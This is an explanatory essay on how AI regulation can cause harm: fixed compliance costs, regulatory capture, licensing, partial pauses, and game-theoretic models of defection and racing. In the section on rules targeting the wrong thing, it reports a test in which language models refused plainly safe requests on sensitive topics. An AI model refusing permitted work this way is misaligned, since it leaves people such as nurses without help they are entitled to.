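# Harms that AI regulation could cause, and how they compare with the harms it is meant to prevent

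## How a rule for AI can cause harm

AI regulation, taken broadly, is any binding or agreed limit on building, releasing or using artificial intelligence. It includes laws, licences, export controls on chips, treaties between states and joint commitments by companies. Governments and companies adopt these limits to prevent harms ranging from biased loan decisions to cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. But the limits can also cause harm. An audit may cost so much that only the richest companies can afford it, and a country that restrains its developers may fall behind one that does not.

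American state legislators now face this problem in a large number of bills. They introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 became law. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report these figures in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for the Institute for Law & AI, and warn that few AI policies come without trade-offs.

### With the rule and without it

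A side effect of a regulation is a harm that would not have occurred without it. Identifying one requires comparing what happens with the rule to what happens without it, all else being equal. We can observe only one of these, and most mistakes about side effects come from guessing carelessly at the other.

In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (1998) discusses workers who strip asbestos from buildings or clean up toxic waste, some of whom get hurt. Without the law that ordered the cleanup, these workers would have held other jobs, some of them dangerous too, so the law is responsible only for the difference between the two risks. Similarly, if a small developer closes in the year a new AI law takes effect, the closure is a side effect only if the firm would have survived without the law. Comparing the years before and after the law took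 effect can't show this, because the market would have changed anyway.

A rule can fail to prevent a harm without causing a new one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in American chip controls through which Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. To the extent that they did, the controls failed, but the developers were no better off than they would have been without controls. The controls would cause a new harm if they pushed a rival state to build a chip industry that it would not otherwise have built, and this industry later sold to buyers whom nobody can monitor. This side effect could follow even if the controls worked perfectly for years. Stricter enforcement may fix a failing rule, but it can make a side effect worse.

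Even a useless rule has a compliance cost, meaning what a developer spends to meet it in money, staff and delay.

### Models, thresholds and pauses

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", which determine how it responds. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. The image generator Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model. Its competitor Midjourney is a closed model, which users can reach only through the company's own service. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, but people who hold them do not depend on a company's prices or goodwill.

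Most proposals for frontier models contain a threshold, a level of computing power, cost or revenue above which the rule applies. Utah's failed HB 286, for example, would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), with the heaviest duties reserved for those earning at least $500 million a year. Those companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A draft federal bill of June 2026 used the same revenue figure, which would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

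A licence is stricter than a duty to publish or report, because the company must get permission from an authority before it acts. American chip exports to China work this way. The Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip or assemble servers with it, according to a newspaper investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise.

A pause goes further still. It is an agreed or imposed halt to training or releasing models above some level. Chip factories would presumably keep running during a pause, so computing power would accumulate that developers could use as soon as the pause ended. This accumulated computing power is called hardware overhang. If the overhang is large, capability might jump suddenly when the pause ends.

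Parties to any agreement of this sort may be tempted to defect, meaning to break or leave it, openly or secretly, while others keep to it. They check on one another through verification, some of which is mundane. For instance, Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

### Four routes from a rule to a harm

Side effects of AI rules can arise in several ways, and the evidence that would confirm one of them may say nothing about another.

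A rule can concentrate capability, leaving fewer companies in control of the most powerful AI, even when everyone complies. If a law required a $20 million outside audit for every model above a threshold, a company with revenue in the billions would pay and continue, but a start-up with forty employees would stop training large models. The drafters may not have intended this concentration, or it may result from regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that should restrain them.

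A rule can cause harm if only some developers obey it. Suppose three of the four leading developers pause training for a year and the fourth does not. At the end of the year, the company that cared least about the reason for pausing is ahead.

A rule can also cause harm by targeting the wrong thing. For example, a law might make developers liable whenever a model's answer contributes to a crime. A cautious developer would then train its model to refuse anything that resembles a dangerous question. A nurse who asks about lethal doses would get no answer, while a poisoner would turn to a model without such training. Curl and Rozenshtein worry about this kind of over-caution, and cite a test in which language models sometimes refused plainly safe requests that mentioned a sensitive topic. The test does not show that regulation causes these refusals, since developers also train models to refuse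 for reasons of their own.

Finally, a rule can delay benefits. If a system that detects tumours earlier than doctors do must wait a year for approval, some patients will learn of their illness too late. Nobody can identify those patients, so the harm is easy to overlook and also easy to exaggerate. Sometimes delay is the purpose of a rule, as with a pause, and the same delay then both protects people and holds back benefits.

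A single rule can cause harm in several of these ways, and fixing one problem may create another. A policy that spreads AI among many developers counters concentration, but, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe, it may also make rules harder to enforce, and weak enforcement favours whoever ignores them.

### Risk trade-offs

The problem is much older than AI. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collected cases from health and environmental policy and supplied the standard terms. The target risk is the one a measure is meant to reduce. A countervailing risk is the chance of a bad outcome that results from the measure itself. Medicine is similar, since most treatments that work also have side effects.

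A safety measure can kill some people while saving more, as airbags in American cars did. Wiener reports that, by the government's count in early 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or one death for about 79 lives saved. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or one death for about five lives saved. Regulators could weaken the airbags, which would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Or they could wait for, or pay for, a "smart" airbag that protects both, the kind of improvement Wiener calls "risk-superior". Similarly, a lawmaker whose audit rule is too heavy for small developers could exempt them, with some loss of protection, or find a cheaper audit.

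Graham and Wiener also sort trade-offs by who bears the new risk and whether it resembles the old one.

| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| Different people | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

The passenger airbag is a risk transfer because it prevents some adult deaths in crashes but causes some deaths among children. Many of the alleged side effects of AI rules are a different kind of harm from the one the rule is meant to prevent. An audit law, for example, may reduce the danger of a cyberattack but leave customers with fewer suppliers, and no common unit exists for comparing the two. A pause in one country that lets a more reckless developer elsewhere take the lead is closer to a risk offset, because it brings back the same danger the pause was meant to reduce.

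Wiener argues that officials neglect such effects mainly because responsibility is divided. Each agency watches its own risk, and the side effects fall to another agency. He also blames vocal interest groups, which distort attention, and the cost of studying side effects. In his view, regulators need not avoid every side effect, but they should seek the largest net reduction in risk and spend no more on the analysis than the errors it prevents would cost.

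Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, explained in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990) how strict rules for new risks can preserve older and larger ones. If emission standards apply only to new cars and raise their price, some drivers keep their old, dirtier cars for longer, and pollution may go up. This happens because new products have to pass a test that old ones did not. An AI rule could have the same effect if a slow approval process kept customers on an older and less secure model. It could also preserve the human practice that AI might replace. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that restricting automated lending and hiring decisions because they are biased may return those decisions to people who have biases of their own.

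Sunstein later used the argument against the precautionary principle, the view that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that every option carries risks, so applying the principle consistently would forbid every step, "including no step at all". This reasoning defeats both the claim that a strict AI rule must be the safe choice and the claim that having no rule must be.

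None of this shows that side effects are usually large. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple wrote in 1985 that nobody knew how often safety measures shifted risk in this way, but that many if not most certainly worked without a conspicuous shift. Wiener thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of American risk regulation had helped more than it hurt, though he concedes this is hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened under different rules. He adds that some of the familiar examples of side effects are no doubt exaggerated.

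Rules can also have unplanned benefits, and people who search only for unplanned harms will judge regulation to be worse than it is. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, gives the example of tighter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to reduce air pollution and did, but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. A fair account of an AI rule would have to include such gains. For instance, an incident report that the law requires for catastrophic risks could also expose an ordinary security flaw.

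A regulator that examines a plausible harm from its own rule may judge it negligible, as happened in an ozone case described in the same article. Opponents of a stricter American limit on ground-level ozone argued that the gas screens out ultraviolet light, so reducing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. A federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider the effect. In 2001 the agency proposed keeping its limit because it judged the harm negligible compared with the health benefits, although two economists complained that it had given the scientific evidence too little weight.

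### Rules in force or proposed in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Instead, it has a mixture of regional law, state law, trade policy and promises.

- European Union: the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, since August 2025. Models that pose a "systemic risk" carry further duties.
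- American states: California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for frontier models, which Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, mentions. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026. Colorado replaced its AI Act of 2024 with a version based on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
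- The FRONTIER Act: this federal bill, introduced on 23 July 2026, would set duties according to a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. It applies above 10^26 operations. The original text would have blocked new state duties in the areas it covers. A revision that one of its authors outlined on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
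- Voluntary accords: companies promise safety measures to governments or to one another without a legal obligation. The commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are an example.
- Chip export controls: the United States requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and members of Congress want to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill, Lau and colleagues report.
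- The US–China dialogue: the two governments have a channel for talks about AI, which is not a treaty.

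## The view that rules concentrate capability

Most American bills on frontier models would apply to the handful of companies that train the largest ones. Some critics of these bills argue that even if everyone obeys a safety law, it can leave a few companies in control of the most powerful AI, and that this would be worse than the misuse the law prevents.

### Safety through control of access

Jeremy Howard, a programmer who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, stated this view early and thoroughly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps a licence to release or even train them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. One of them, Yo Shavit, helped Howard strengthen the critique.

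The argument starts from the fact that a large AI model, like a pen or a computer, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A developer that has to give such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the model for new tasks, study its internal workings and use it to build a better successor, while everyone else can do only what the service permits.

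How much concentration matters depends on how powerful AI becomes. If progress levels off, Howard thinks the rules would be unnecessary and would give some companies an undeserved advantage, which he considers a shame but tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few groups with full access could become stronger than any state, and he notes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies. The argument is awkward for supporters of strict rules, because their own warnings about powerful AI are also reasons to worry about who holds it.

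Howard also expects the controls to fail. A thief can copy a model's weights and pass them on. A rich company or a government could train its own model, which he estimated would cost about $100 million. To prevent this, he argues, a government would have to monitor every computer, since gamers own the same kind of chips and could train a model together over the internet.

Howard argues that a rule could fail to contain a model and still concentrate it, because the rule would fail unevenly. Large companies, governments and criminals would all get the full model one way or another, while people who obey the law would be limited to the narrow service.

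He would rather regulate what people do with AI than how developers train it. Someone who uses a model to commit a crime would be liable, as with any other tool. Anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety audit first. Researchers in computer security and biological weapons would have full access to the best models to find and counter threats. Reasoning alone can't settle whether these defenders would stay ahead of attackers who also have open-weight models.

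Two of the essay's arguments are weaker now than when Howard made them. He reasoned that training a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But developers now use their own models before anyone else does, including to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Howard also believed there was plenty of time, citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. But by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all said they supported some kind of slowdown. These developments weaken his case for waiting but not his case about power, which was always about a world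 in which AI is very capable.

### A fixed cost and two companies

A simpler argument is about money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports. One developer has $20 million in annual revenue and another has $5 billion, and each keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
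| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Profit before the law | $4 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of the law | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 50% | 0.2% |
| Result after the law | $6 million loss | $990 million profit |

The small developer must find new money or close, while the large one is barely affected and may even gain. If the large developer gains customers who bring in $50 million a year, the extra profit at the same margin covers the whole cost of the law, so the closure of three such rivals could more than pay for its audits. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes how established companies use rules to raise their rivals' costs, and then charge more or take a larger share of the market.

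The result depends on the cost being fixed. If the law instead cost each company 0.2% of its revenue, the small developer would pay $40,000. Real rules fall between the two, since every company needs at least one lawyer to read the law but handles more incident reports as it gains customers. The nearest evidence for how large the burden might be comes from economists' studies of how Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, affected small firms.

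### Licences and gatekeepers

Howard points out that under the white paper's licensing proposal, a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as those established companies already have. The board that grants or refuses permission would decide who may build the most powerful technology on the planet, and he thinks this might make it the most powerful group in the world. Companies would therefore have strong reasons to influence its members.

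No gatekeeper controls a model once its weights are published, so its developer cannot promise that it will stay safe. The white paper suggested that it might be prudent to hold back open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that safe deployment was feasible. Howard replied that an open model could never provide the same guarantee as a closed one, even if it was trained in the same way on the same data, because any user can retrain it. A standard that requires such a guarantee could therefore exclude open models without mentioning them.

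*The case for a little AI regulation*, Casey Newton's November 2023 article in the newsletter Platformer, explains the critics' case with an analogy that he admits is too glib. In it, someone has just invented the hammer, and worried citizens demand that every buyer get a government licence. The alternative is to sell hammers freely, make assault a crime and pay for police. Most people use their hammers to build things, and the system mostly works. The analogy holds only if the police can deal with the damage afterwards, which they can when one person has a hammer but might not be able to when one person has an engineered virus.

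A government could have the power to block AI models without requiring developers to get a licence. A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes another bill, which Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Only the Commerce Department could act under that bill, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer could therefore release a model without permission unless a judge stopped it.

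This is a much weaker gatekeeper than the board that Howard feared, though it may still favour closed models. A court can order a company to switch off a service, but not to recall published weights. To have any effect on open-weight models, the government has to act before release, and a developer that expects this may decide not to publish. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, treats such restrictions as currently a greater risk than the security of open models. It adds that the heads of closed laboratories have strengthened the suspicion by calling their open competitors inherently risky.

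### How a freeze preserves the ranking

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow its gains in capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours. Smaller companies revived the argument in a new form, objecting that a slowdown would keep the current leaders ahead. NPR collected their statements in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

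David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. While everyone keeps training, a follower can hope to overtake the leader with its next release, but a freeze on training would keep it six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Bellamy expects that whoever has the strongest model when the freeze begins will dominate the market.

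Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said the leading laboratories also have the most computing power, capital and distribution. He objected specifically to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown", which he said would lock in these advantages. The AI company Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, warned that rivals who can't compete on quality must either sell themselves to the leader or go out of business. Four customers have sued over the alleged agreement to slow down.

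How far these objections apply depends on what the rule stops. If three developers' models score 100, 90 and 70 on a capability test, a ban on all training leaves those scores unchanged, while a ceiling at 100 stops only the leader and lets the other two catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams lists among his proposals a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Such a wait would bind the leaders first and might narrow their lead. Frosst's point about computing power still counts against a ceiling, because the leader could keep buying chips and pull away again once the ceiling rose.

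A different complaint is that the leaders would make more money. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models. The laboratories could save billions on training and sell what they already have, which would please investors as they prepare to list on the stock market. But if customers care little about the newest model, being six months behind should hurt Bellamy's institute less than he fears. Both complaints could be true if a few heavy users insist on the best model and the rest don't. PYMNTS cites some support for this from an index by the payments company Ramp, in which the top 1% of businesses account for most of what model companies earn from business customers.

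States can reason as start-ups do. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China will not sign an agreement that preserves long-run American dominance in AI, because it would do better to keep competing. A freeze that suits the leader is therefore hard to negotiate.

### Regulatory capture

The suspicion that companies ask for rules in order to hurt competitors has a long history in economics. George Stigler gave it its standard form in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it, contrary to the common view that the public imposes it. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to use the state to control entry, and the resulting policies to often slow the growth of new firms.

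The theory explains why voters let this happen. Suppose a rule raises the price of an AI subscription by $2 a year for 100 million users, and four companies split the $200 million equally. Each user loses too little to write to a legislator about it, while each company gains $50 million a year, enough to hire many lobbyists.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes in its case against a central AI regulator. Officials who know little about a technology ask the people who do, and most of those people work for the companies. Frontier AI meets the three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

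Sincere campaigners can unintentionally help industry lobbyists. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after American bans on Sunday liquor sales, which churches supported on moral grounds and illegal sellers supported for profit. R Street applies the idea to new technologies, arguing that legislators start out knowing almost nothing, so the first groups to warn them shape how they see the problem. Once the agenda is about controlling harm, industry lobbyists can shape the details of the rules in their favor.

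But capture doesn't always produce heavy rules. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American agency in charge of offshore drilling let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without legally required permits. A lenient regulator suited all of those companies, so they had no need to burden their rivals. An AI company with influence over its regulator might likewise prefer a weak audit to an expensive one that keeps out competitors. Organizations outside the AI industry could seek influence too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will threaten the income of schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, any of which might try to turn a regulator against it.

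### Does the companies' support count against a rule?

Critics often infer that a rule is bad from the leading companies' support for it. Such critics could cite Karpf (2026), who notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

A safety rule can be worth having even if the companies lobbying for it have commercial motives. A smoke alarm maker will gladly lobby for a law that requires an alarm in every flat, and the law still saves lives. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the competition-policy expert Max von Thun calls the developers' safety views "very genuinely held" but still sees commercial motives behind their proposals. These companies have few durable advantages over cheaper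 rivals, and the best open-weight models trail theirs by just over four months. A company in that position would want protection from competitors whether or not the danger was real, so its support for a rule is very weak evidence about the danger.

If a company campaigns for a rule, it probably expects to bear the cost more easily than its rivals can. That is a good reason to check whom the rule covers and whether each duty improves safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission and has delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence of sincerity, though even a sincere company may support a rule that is badly designed.

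The leading companies do not all want the same thing. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Cohere and Perplexity compete with the companies that proposed the slowdown, and the founders and venture capitalists in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. Rejecting arguments because of a commercial motive would exclude almost everyone in the industry from the debate.

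Karpf himself thinks that a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change the incentives. He opposes letting the industry police itself. Fear of regulatory capture can therefore support the case for an independent regulator as well as the case against regulation.

### Exemptions for small developers

Exempting small firms is the obvious reply to the fixed-cost argument. The law firm Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework of June 2026, on which its draft bill builds, would exempt most companies. It would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The small developer in the invented example would pay nothing, instead of 50% of its revenue. A company with revenues just above $500 million would still pay the full $10 million,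 but that is about 2% of its revenue. Several existing laws have similar exemptions.

People who hold the concentration view can answer that an exemption protects a company only while it stays small. A company that might displace the leaders would eventually have to outgrow the exemption, and its investors know this. A threshold based on computing power can also cover more developers over time, because computing gets cheaper while the number in the statute stays the same.

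Duties may also spread through contracts. Baker Botts advises businesses that build, buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their suppliers now, because it expects these practices to shape future contracts. Customers could still demand the paperwork from a start-up that the law exempts, though some would do so without any law.

Exemptions do much less to address Howard's concern, which is who has full access to the most capable models, because a high threshold still covers those models. A law that exempted every small firm but kept frontier weights inside five companies would solve the problem of compliance costs but not the one he raises. His argument would have little force against a law that only required those five companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, since it would not restrict access.

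### Would AI concentrate anyway?

The cost of training a frontier model may be enough to keep the number of developers small. Chakravorti, in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?*, warns that new rules may add to the market power of the leading companies, but he first explains why the industry is already prone to concentration. Howard lists several reasons himself. Better models help a company build the next ones, and more users supply more data. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

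If only five companies can afford to train a frontier model, an audit that all five can pay for excludes nobody. The $10 million in the example would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. For a developer that spends $1 million adapting someone else's open-weight model, the same requirement would raise the total cost to $11 million. The fixed-cost argument is therefore weakest at the frontier, where most of the proposed rules apply, and strongest against rules that also cover developers well below it.

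Holders of the view answer that rules shouldn't add to concentration in a market that already tends towards it, especially if the effect is hard to reverse. They also answer that concentration isn't inevitable. If open-weight models really are only about four months behind, competition is working, and a rule that stopped their release could end it. Howard noted in 2023 that even if a frontier model came to cost more than $1 billion, hundreds of companies could still afford to train one. If he was right, then under a licensing system, who has the most capable models would depend on licences rather than the cost of training.

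## The view that restraint rewards those who ignore it

If only some developers obey a freeze on training, the others gain ground, and they may be the least careful. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this case in 2023, a few months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. She argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would raise the risk of catastrophe.

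### Where the research would go

Belrose distinguishes an ideal pause, a treaty that binds every government able to develop powerful AI, from a realistic one, which covers the United States and some of its allies. She thinks the treaty is very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous wealth and military strength by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing to develop AI in secret.

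Belrose expects governments outside a pause on AI development to seek investment and try to overtake the pausing countries while they can. The researchers who worry least about safety would join laboratories in those non-pausing countries, perhaps remotely. Hidden laboratories would also appear inside the pausing countries and train models on computers abroad. This is practical, since Chinese developers have been able to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. She presumes that illegal laboratories would care less about safety than legal ones.

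She also expects relations between the two groups of countries to turn hostile. As the outsiders caught up, the pausing countries would face growing pressure to lift the pause, and might be increasingly tempted to stop the outsiders by force. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a worldwide ban, who wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

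Belrose says some of these predictions are probably wrong. She also assumes that AI outside the pause would improve at a "somewhat reduced pace", so even on her account a partial pause would slow AI progress worldwide a little, as well as changing who leads. Whether the lead changes depends on how long the pause lasts compared with the leader's head start. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a closed developer that paused alone for three months might still be ahead of them at the end, but after a year it probably would not be.

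Others make the same argument about states. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that if America alone stopped work on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. OpenAI has warned that developers will move to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this reasoning, arguing that the "wild west" of Chinese AI is largely a myth. If China also restrains its developers, those developers gain less from American restraint, and American developers gain less by moving to China.

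Game theorists have done little to model companies' relocation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a study of how users, developers and regulators influence one another, mentions that companies may move to avoid burdensome rules but leaves this out of its model.

### Enforcement and the indefinite pause

Belrose also objects to a pause that would work. She thinks enforcing one worldwide would require institutions so powerful that they would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. For the details, she refers to Matthew Barnett, who wrote about indefinite pauses for the same debate.

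Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments could pass an indefinite ban or extend a temporary one. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a plan to close every plant. Rules could also be so strict that they amount to a ban, as he thinks has partly happened with American nuclear power, where capacity has been flat since about 1990. He argues that an AI pause could easily become indefinite if it ends only when developers prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that.

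A pause would become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. Barnett cites an estimate which implies that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and that much computing cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress would cancel the increase. Better algorithms would lower the cost further. He concludes that stopping everyone for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state that monitored scientists as well as data centres.

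Barnett admitted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was imminent. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, and he was sympathetic to compulsory insurance and to licences for deploying powerful systems.

Barnett's critics answer that governments would rather let a pause lapse than build a police state to preserve it. If they are right, a long pause would probably fail before it became tyrannical. Barnett's examples are also mixed, since scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Much of his argument also assumes a future in which training is cheap. As long as training a frontier model requires a large data centre, inspectors have far fewer places to watch. The danger of tyranny is therefore a much better argument against a thirty-year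 pause than against a two-year one.

### The incentive to defect

An invented example shows why a party might break an agreement that it wants to exist. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each eventually gets benefits worth 6 points. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the 10 points, worth 5 on average. Racing by either state could also cause a disaster that hurts both, and this risk lowers each state's result by 2 points on average. The first number in each cell is A's result.

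| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by pausing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and loses 2 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each when they could have had 6 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as one. It assumes that states want security, which it measures as their own capability minus some multiple of their rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses.

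The dilemma disappears if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose the risk of disaster costs each state 6 points instead of 2.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | −6, 4 |
| A races | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, because 6 is more than 4, but it still prefers to race if B races. Each state will therefore keep the agreement if it trusts the other to keep it. In this example, A starts to prefer pausing when B pauses once the expected loss exceeds 4 points.

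*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between racing and pausing for a leading and a trailing state. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in the model, which has four possible outcomes. Both states race if they fear each other's lead more than the catastrophe, and they are most tempted to do so when they are nearly level. Both pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough. In between, they may face the trust problem shown in the second table, or the leader may pause while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake and is less concerned about the danger. Belrose fears this last outcome. A smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

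*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two firms that can change speed at any time. They race when the hazard is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome can last when the hazard is in between.

The outcomes in these models depend on how dangerous the parties believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that belief in the danger is spreading, and cite statements by scientists and polls in which most Americans want superintelligence delayed until it is safe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Polls of Americans are also weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. Belrose doubted that anyone could persuade every government that AI is as dangerous as the pessimists believe, and noted that the Chinese public was among the most optimistic about AI.

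### How ten parties can fail

An agreement may need more than two parties. If each of ten parties independently has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%. If each year's decisions are also independent of earlier years, the chance that all ten comply for five years in a row is about 8%. For a 95% chance that all ten comply in a given year, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

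The parties' decisions are not independent if they react to one another or to the same events. They may all comply because they trust the same inspectors, or all leave because one of them did. If their decisions always coincide, there is a 95% chance that all comply and a 5% chance that all defect and the agreement collapses. The chance that all comply can also be lower than 60%. If a defection by one party always made the others stay, so that no two ever defected together, the ten separate 5% chances of a breach would add up to 50%, and all would comply only half the time. So when each party is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten comply can be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

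Some agreements also don't need every party to comply. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at most one defects is about 91%. A single defector with few advanced chips may do no harm, but if a leading developer defects, the pause has failed at its main purpose.

### A race the least careful can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

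A team with capability 1.5 that takes full precautions scores 0.5. A less able team with capability 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.8 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

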